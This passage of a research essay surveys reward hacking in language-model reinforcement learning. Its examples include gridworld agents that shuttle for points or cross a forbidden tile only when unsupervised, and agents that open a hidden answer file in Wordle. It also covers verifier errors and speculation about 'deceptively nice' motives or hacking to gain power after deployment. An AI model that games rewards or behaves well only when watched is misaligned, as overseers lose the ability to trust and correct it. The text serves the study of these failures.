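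They did not identify any exploit, and the policy may have earned its training reward with correct answers. By step 240 it had gone through the same problems about 15 times, so overfitting could explain much of the gap. Splitting the same model across two GPUs instead of running it on one also raised the test accuracy from 58.4% to 66.2%. The GRPO model was very sensitive to the temperature used in testing. On a standard maths test it scored 73.8% at the training temperature of 1.0, 66.8% at 0.1 and 0.4% at 1.5. A gap between training and test accuracy can therefore appear without any cheating, so a study of temperature and hacking would have to check the responses themselves.

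## Gridworld agents that settle on a hack before finding the intended behaviour

In a gridworld, an agent moves one cell at a time around a small board. A program can score every move, which makes it easy to tell cheating from overfitting. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built nine such boards at DeepMind. On some of them, the agent receives only a proxy reward, which differs from the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boards into text and trained language models on four of them. They conclude that the models get stuck on a hack because they never try the intended behaviour.

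### Boat Race and Absent Supervisor

Boat Race is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The four corner cells are plain, and the four between them have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow. The designers want it to complete clockwise laps, but it can also earn the 3 points repeatedly by stepping back and forth between a corner and the next arrow cell. The true reward adds 1 for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for each anticlockwise one, so moving back and forth scores zero.

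In Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A short route crosses a forbidden tile, and a longer one goes around it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the board shows whether it is there. Crossing the tile always subtracts 30 points from the true reward, but subtracts them from the proxy reward only when the supervisor is present. The agent should take the long route every time.

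### What the models learned

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in episodes of up to 50 steps. At each step, the prompt shows the board and the model's last two moves, and the model writes some reasoning and picks a direction. The prompt doesn't mention the goal or the rewards, so the model can learn about them only through the training updates.

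Models of every size learned to shuttle in Boat Race. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, while doing laps for 50 steps would give a true reward of about 50. Training produced the gap between proxy and true reward, since the untrained models' proxy rewards were no higher than their true rewards. It also raised the true reward, which had been between −29 and −23.

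Çağatan and Zhao argue that the policy learned the hack because it was the nearest source of reward. Judging by their proxy rewards, between −36 and −24, the untrained models already entered arrow cells the right way about five to nine times per episode. Episodes with more of these entries scored higher than others in their group, so GRPO made their moves more likely. The policy soon shuttled almost all the time and, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never sampled the laps that the designers wanted.

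The paper gives the same explanation for Absent Supervisor. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, though its training on both boards stopped before it had fully converged.

### Whether the intended route would have earned more

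Finding the intended route changes a policy only if that route earns more proxy reward than the hack, and in Boat Race it doesn't. An agent can enter an arrow cell at most every second step, so 50 steps allow 25 entries. The maximum proxy reward is therefore 25 × 3 − 50 = 25, which perfect laps and perfect shuttling both earn. In a test without training, the much larger model Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps and earned 24.1, only about two points more than the trained models earned by shuttling. If a group contained two episodes of perfect laps and two of perfect shuttling, all four advantages would be zero.

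However, shuttling is easier to learn because it takes only two correct moves, repeated, while a lap takes the right move in each of eight cells. A policy that sails correctly for 20 steps and then pushes against a wall for 30 earns 10 − 30 = −20. Early attempts at laps would therefore tend to earn less than shuttling, even though perfect laps would not.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the payoffs for one version of the Absent Supervisor board. Without the supervisor, the short route earns a proxy reward of 47 and a true reward of 17, while the long route earns 41 on both.

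| Behaviour | Proxy, supervised | Proxy, unsupervised | Average proxy | Average true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross the tile | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Always go around | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Go around only when supervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

Going around the tile only when supervised earns the highest proxy reward. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25, each four points below the row for this behaviour, which is consistent with it behaving this way but wasting a few steps. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 25 and 10, each seven points below the row for always crossing the tile.

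The exact match depends on Gallego's version of the board, but the largest model must have found the safe route whatever the layout. The agent gets 50 for the goal and loses 30 for the tile, so an episode that crosses the tile always has a true reward below 20. The model could average 25 only by taking the safe route in some episodes. It probably did so mainly when the supervisor was there.

More samples of the safe route would not have corrected this. Suppose four unsupervised episodes start from the same board, and three cross the tile while one goes around it. Their rewards are 47, 47, 47 and 41, so the safe episode gets an advantage of −1.73 and each unsafe one gets +0.58. Because the policy sampled the safe route and it scored below the group's average, the update makes that route less likely.

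A third board, Island Navigation, fits Çağatan and Zhao's explanation much better. Its proxy and true rewards are identical. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, and entering the water ends the episode. The models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which lost them only a few points, whereas wandering for 50 steps lost 50. GRPO therefore reinforced drowning quickly. Reaching the goal would have earned far more than either, so a policy that sampled it would have received a strong training signal to change. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the result did not hold across runs.

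### Agents without a language model's habits

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the language model's "initial competence", meaning it can read the board and heads straight for the nearest reward. The untrained models were not very competent, though. In Absent Supervisor, neither the 1.5- nor the 7-billion-parameter model reached the goal in any of its 50 test episodes.

Agents that started with no knowledge of boards also learned these hacks. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Rainbow began with completely random moves and gradually reduced their share to 1%, while A2C had an entropy bonus. Both learned to shuttle in Boat Race and to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a network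 with 15,749 parameters also finds the Boat Race exploit by itself when trained on the proxy reward. A language model's habits may speed up the discovery of these hacks, but agents can find them without those habits.

A language model's initial behaviour still matters when two behaviours get the same reward. In Gallego's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash sailed laps without any training, given a prompt that explained the reward for arrow cells. Gallego then let each model rewrite its own instructions after seeing its rewards. Claude's median proxy reward fell from 10 to −5 and its true reward from 20 to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but Claude lost proxy reward as well, so it had replaced a good plan with a bad one. When the feedback also included a warning after each anticlockwise move, Claude kept sailing laps.

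### Attempts to make the policy explore

Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to training, and none led to the intended behaviour.

They first replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual moves made from the same position in different episodes. This didn't change the results in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. Comparing moves can't favour a route that no episode in the group takes, and in unsupervised episodes of Absent Supervisor it would favour crossing the tile anyway.

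They then lengthened the history in the prompt from two steps to ten so that the model could notice when it was repeating itself. This made no difference in Absent Supervisor. Noticing the repetition may not be enough to stop it. In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini, tested without training, wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued to do so.

In another prompt, Çağatan and Zhao told the model to value unexplored areas and to ask whether the obvious move was really the best. In Absent Supervisor, this only delayed the hack: the policy explored more at first, but settled on the short route once it had found how much reward that route gave. They did not report testing this prompt or GiGPO in Boat Race.

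Finally, Çağatan and Zhao added an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits as before. With 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards varied erratically at large negative values. The paper shows no curves for these runs. It also describes no coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, so a value in that range might be useful.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain why a bonus can ruin long answers. Like a high temperature, it makes nonsense tokens slightly more likely at every step, so the risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, an answer of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in the gridworld experiments, has only a 13% chance of containing none. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points with a 32-token limit and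 by 64 points, to almost zero, with a 512-token limit. The same coefficient had no visible effect in the gridworlds, so a value that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in another. Their own method applies the bonus only among tokens that the model already gives a reasonable probability. This keeps the text coherent, but it still varies the output one token at a time.

The gridworld experiments did not test larger groups or compare training temperatures. Each group had only four rollouts, so a route that the policy takes once in 100 episodes would appear in about 4% of groups. Such a route would appear more often in larger groups, though in Boat Race it would still receive no more reward than shuttling. Çağatan and Zhao give a temperature of 0.4 for validation but none for training.

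### Random moves and sustained plans

A lap requires the same kind of choice many times in a row. Suppose a shuttling policy steps back from an arrow cell with probability 0.9, continues clockwise with probability 0.1, and always makes the right move in the corners. Starting from a corner, it completes a lap without turning back only if it continues at all four arrow cells, which happens with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If a higher temperature raises the chance of continuing from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of such a lap is still only 0.8%. A policy that instead went clockwise for the whole episode in one episode out of ten would complete laps in 10% of its episodes.

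The gridworld prompt makes it hard for the model to stick to such a decision. The prompt includes the model's recent positions and moves but not its earlier reasoning, so at each step the model has to infer what it was trying to do from its last few moves.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this difference. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy at a high temperature, then writes the action at a lower one. In a phone-control task, the model had to change a file's extension through a menu. Ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different points on the filename, which all had the same effect. With varied strategies, the taps landed on different controls, including the right menu. During training, the method also shows the model some of its earlier strategies and prompts it to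 improve on those that failed.

On a set of hard programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The strategy method reached a success rate of 73% per attempt, exceeding that 69%, while the best of the other training methods reached 64%. Two methods that rewarded entropy or novel outputs raised the policy's entropy but did not exceed the starting model's 69%. In a separate test on 144 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times each, training an 8-billion-parameter model worked better with two temperatures than with either one throughout. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, hardly benefited, probably because it couldn't produce or follow useful strategies.

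This is good evidence that varying plans finds solutions that varying tokens misses. But Szot and colleagues did not test tasks with a planted hack. In Island Navigation, a new plan that reached the goal would earn a large advantage. In Boat Race, a plan to sail laps would earn no more than shuttling, and the method would select successful shuttling as a strategy to imitate.

### Games in which the hack takes longer to find

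In Boat Race, the hack begins one step from the start. In the *Hack-Verifiable Environments* games, by contrast, ordinary play is obvious and the agent has to look for the hack. In one experiment, agents played Wordle with access to a file system where the researchers had hidden the answer in a file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again in later games.

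No training took place, so the agents repeated the hack from memory, not because an update had reinforced it. An agent that has found the file can look in the same place in the next game. Some of the repetition could also come from differences between series, since an agent that happens to search the files early may be more likely to search them throughout its series.

Encouraging exploration in such a setting could increase hacking. A further experiment varied how hard the answer file was to find, from stating its location in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it among many folders. Hacking became rarer as the difficulty increased. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 hacked in all 30 runs when the prompt gave the location, and in none when they had to find the file themselves. They were willing to use the answer once they knew where it was, although they may have taken the prompt's directions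 as permission.

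## When training suppresses or amplifies a hack that is already sampled

If a policy already samples a hack, training may make the hack more or less common, and researchers give two accounts of how this happens. In the first, the trained policy inherits hacks from the starting policy, because training makes all accepted responses more likely but keeps the ratio of hacks to correct answers about the same. At the KL-penalised optimum, the ratio is exactly the same. In the second, training amplifies hacks until they displace correct answers, as in Countdown-Code.

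Studies of random verifier errors support the first account. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards while training Qwen3-8B on short programming tasks. Average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes more generally that if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, its errors mostly slow training and don't change the final result.

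Random verifier errors are fairly harmless because they average out. If a verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct program still gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program gets as much reward as a correct one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that such systematic errors can delay learning, stop it early or make it collapse, and that the verifier's overall error rate doesn't predict which will happen.

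### Errors in an existing test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied systematic errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with GRPO for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and criteria before seeing the results.

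Training on the original tests did little measurable harm. On tasks outside the training set, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would be acceptable. However, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points.

In the runs with the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Close to half of the programs that failed were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

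The errors were also predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Tasks with a higher share before training tended to have a higher share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In an exploratory check, Zhang also looked at 11 errors that recurred in training. Nine of them were at least as common in the wrong programs that the tests accepted from untrained models as in those from trained models.

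Training had chances to amplify these errors. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false pass, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. The share of false passes still didn't grow. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them the data were too noisy to rule out a rise of about four points.

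All of this fits inheritance, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks. But the errors were specific to their tasks, and no single trick worked across the training set. Errors varied even within a task. In the task that produced the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different.

### A hack that took over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a task in which copying a hint always earns full reward. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. The hint in every prompt has the correct last two digits but a mistake in the first ten.

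In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B was first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. The resulting policy answered correctly 30.5% of the time and hacked 39.1% of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO with only 16 responses per round, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness collapsed in all five runs, and again when the policy started from a different mixture.

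Moya and colleagues also derive when hacks gain on correct answers. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. With exact, very small updates, the log-odds of hacks against correct answers change at the rate

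p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with q, so hacks become easier to amplify as they become more common. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes the policy prefer hacks over correct answers. That may have happened here, because an update that makes the last two digits right also favours copying the hint.

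The starting share of hacks can therefore decide whether correctness rises or falls. In a simpler simulated task, the verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start. When hacks made up 10% of those accepted responses, correctness rose throughout training. It rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

### How prompts affect each other's answers

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen propose that whether training suppresses or amplifies a hack depends on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. Their argument starts from the softmax gradient described earlier, in which a response's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a pass rate of V, the advantage is 1 − V for an accepted response and −V for a rejected one.

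On a single prompt, this already moves the odds between two accepted answers. If their probabilities are π₁ and π₂, their scores rise by π₁(1 − V) and π₂(1 − V), so the log of their odds changes by

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

times the step size. The more likely answer gains on the other until the pass rate reaches 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same drift towards the dominant answers among correct solutions. A hack that is rarer than the correct answer will thus tend to lose ground on its own prompt.

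Whether training amplifies or suppresses a hack on one prompt also depends on the other prompts, because they all share the same parameters. Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer "97" with 2% probability on each of 64 multiplication prompts and has a pass rate of 50%. Training on a prompt where "97" is rewarded raises that answer's score by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and training on a prompt where it isn't rewarded lowers the score by the same amount. If each change carries over fully to every other prompt, the total change is −0.62 when "97" is rewarded on one prompt and +0.64 when it is rewarded on all 64.

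Once the pass rate has risen to 90%, each prompt where "97" is accepted raises its score by only 0.002, while each prompt where it is rejected lowers the score by 0.018. The score now rises only if "97" is accepted on at least 58 of the 64 prompts. Training can therefore amplify a hack early on and suppress it later. The same arithmetic applied to the AI judges, where a pattern gained only if the judge accepted it more often than the policy's average response.

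If the policy gives the wrong answer different probabilities on different prompts, each prompt's push on the answer's score is weighted by the answer's probability there. This effect raises the score only if the share of the answer's total probability on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. That share is also weighted by how strongly updates on one prompt affect another.

### The multiplication experiment

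Li and colleagues tested this on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The response is always one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99, so they could compute every probability exactly instead of estimating the hacking rate from samples. Their policy was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters.

The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on each prompt. In one version, it accepted a different wrong answer on each of the 64 prompts and rejected that answer on the other 63. In another, it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, and other versions fell between these two. The verifier's error rate was the same in every version because it always accepted one of the 99 possible wrong answers. Initial training included some examples of the accepted wrong answers, so the policy already produced them.

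The main measure is the hack fraction, which is the share of the accepted probability that belongs to the wrong answer, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer worked on every prompt, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 (±0.050) and accuracy at 84.0%.

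The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is within the error margin. The ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, five below the starting level and five above it. The comparison does show that training suppressed the narrow hacks much more than the universal one.

Amplification was much clearer with GRPO, using eight sampled responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. The hack fraction fell by 0.103 when each wrong answer worked on one prompt, and rose by 0.663, to about 0.8, when the same wrong answer worked on every prompt. Training switched from suppressing the hack to amplifying it when the same wrong answer worked on about 27% of prompts.

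To check that shared parameters caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, initially identical to the others but trained only on that prompt. The hack fraction then no longer depended noticeably on how many prompts accepted the same answer. For the universal answer, it fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%. Compared with using separate copies, sharing parameters typically made the odds of giving the wrong answer over the correct one about eight times higher for the universal hack and 2.7 times lower for the narrow ones.

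The number of prompts that accept a wrong answer only roughly predicts whether training will suppress or amplify it, because the starting policy's probability of giving that answer on each prompt also matters. In the main experiment, the starting policy gave a narrow wrong answer with a probability of about 3.3% on the prompt that accepted it and 0.5% elsewhere, so training on the prompts that rejected it had little probability to reduce. In a separate test, the starting policy gave one wrong answer with similar probability on every prompt, and training suppressed that answer even when half the prompts accepted it.

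### Learning rate and verifier repairs

Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, could turn suppression into amplification. The table gives the average change in the hack fraction from its starting value. "Exact" runs used the exact gradient, and "GRPO" runs used sampled responses.

| Learning rate | Exact, one prompt accepts | Exact, all accept | GRPO, one prompt accepts | GRPO, all accept |
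|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | – | – |

The universal answer did better than the narrow ones in every row, but whether either rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. The reward did not reflect this difference. In the exact runs where all prompts accepted the wrong answer, the policy earned nearly full reward at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.003, but the hack fraction hardly rose at the lower rate and rose by 0.6 at the higher one.

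This also shows the limits of the condition in *Rate or Fate?*, because a verifier that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in 99 easily satisfies it. A KL penalty would not have been a simple remedy either. With narrow hacks, training without a strong penalty would have suppressed the hack. A strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

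Li and colleagues then compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 prompts. One wrong answer was the same on every prompt, and the other was different on each. One repair rejected the shared answer and the other rejected the prompt-specific answers, so each removed 64 errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the shared answer was rejected and 90.9% when the prompt-specific answers were rejected. This 8-point difference grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate of 0.003. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so neither repair would have looked inadequate during training.

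Shared parameters explain only part of the difference. A control policy with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a 6-point gap, because the starting policy was more likely to give one kind of wrong answer than the other. Sharing may therefore account for about 32 of the 38 points, but only about 2 of the 8, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Counting errors can still be useful. Zhang found that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false passes. The multiplication results suggest that a developer should also check whether the same mistake passes on many tasks, even if it is rare on each.

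### Can this explain the disagreement?

The mechanism could plausibly explain why the studies conflict. The false passes in MBPP are specific to each task, whereas disabling the test works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code, and copying the hint works on every problem in the digit task. The LeetCode experiments also fit this explanation, because Qwen3-8B learned a single exploit that worked on every problem but struggled with EleutherAI's 26 kinds of exploit.

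Nobody has measured the relevant shares on those models, and Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. It also fits imperfectly, because false passes stayed level in Zhang's main experiment, whereas training suppressed the multiplication policy's narrow hacks.

The experiment is also very small. Errors counted as shared only if they were the same two-digit string, while a language model could repeat the same kind of mistake in many different programs. The hacks were planted, so the policy never had to discover one. Even in this simple setting, other effects between prompts were about as large as the effect through identical answers. The direction predicted from identical answers matched that of the exact total effect of other prompts in 93% of averaged comparisons, but in only 70% of comparisons for individual prompts.

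### Behaviours that reward cannot tell apart

When a hack and a correct answer score the same, the reward favours neither, but shared parameters, starting probabilities and the learning rate can still favour either one. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the training record which is correct unless it contains some other information about correctness.

The proof swaps which of two responses is the hack. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B to the same prompt. In the first case A is correct and B is a hack, and in the second the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same scores in both cases, so the updates and all later rollouts have the same probabilities. A monitor given only this record must treat the cases alike, and will be wrong in at least one of them. An automatic correction that makes B less likely removes hacks in the first case and correct answers in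 the second. More rollouts, or more varied ones, only add responses with the same ambiguous scores.

The proof doesn't rule out a person recognising a hard-coded answer, because the person has knowledge the verifier lacks. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, for correctness and adjusted each update to make the hacks they found less likely. The policy reached 95.2% correctness, compared with 2.2% without the checks. Checking every accepted response gave 97.2%.

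In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from behaviours to motives. They define motives as high-level features inside a model that persist across situations and influence how it acts in new ones, without claiming that the model feels anything. They argue that training explores a model's motives as well as its behaviours. A model that is nice and one that is "deceptively nice" may behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so the reward can hardly favour one over the other. The difference would appear only in situations that training did not cover.

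*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that several quite different motives would all lead to highly rewarded behaviour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this to reward hacking. A model might hack because it wants reward, because it wants to reach deployment and gain power there, or because it has picked up habits such as hard-coding test cases. All three models would hack in training whenever hacking was rewarded, but the post argues that they could act very differently once deployed.

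Riché and colleagues also see an opportunity in this. If a good motive and a bad one earn the same reward, developers could steer a model towards the good one without giving up any reward, so training would put little pressure on the model to get around the steering. Developers could try this by changing how the prompt presents the behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models on Countdown-Code with an added instruction about the loophole, and both hacked nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the hacking almost disappeared.

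That result shows that a rewarded behaviour can depend on the wording of the training prompt. The models may simply have learned to hack when they saw the instruction, so it doesn't show that they had acquired a different motive. Riché and colleagues call the existing evidence suggestive rather than decisive, because no experiment has cleanly separated the effects of shaping motives from those of shaping actions.
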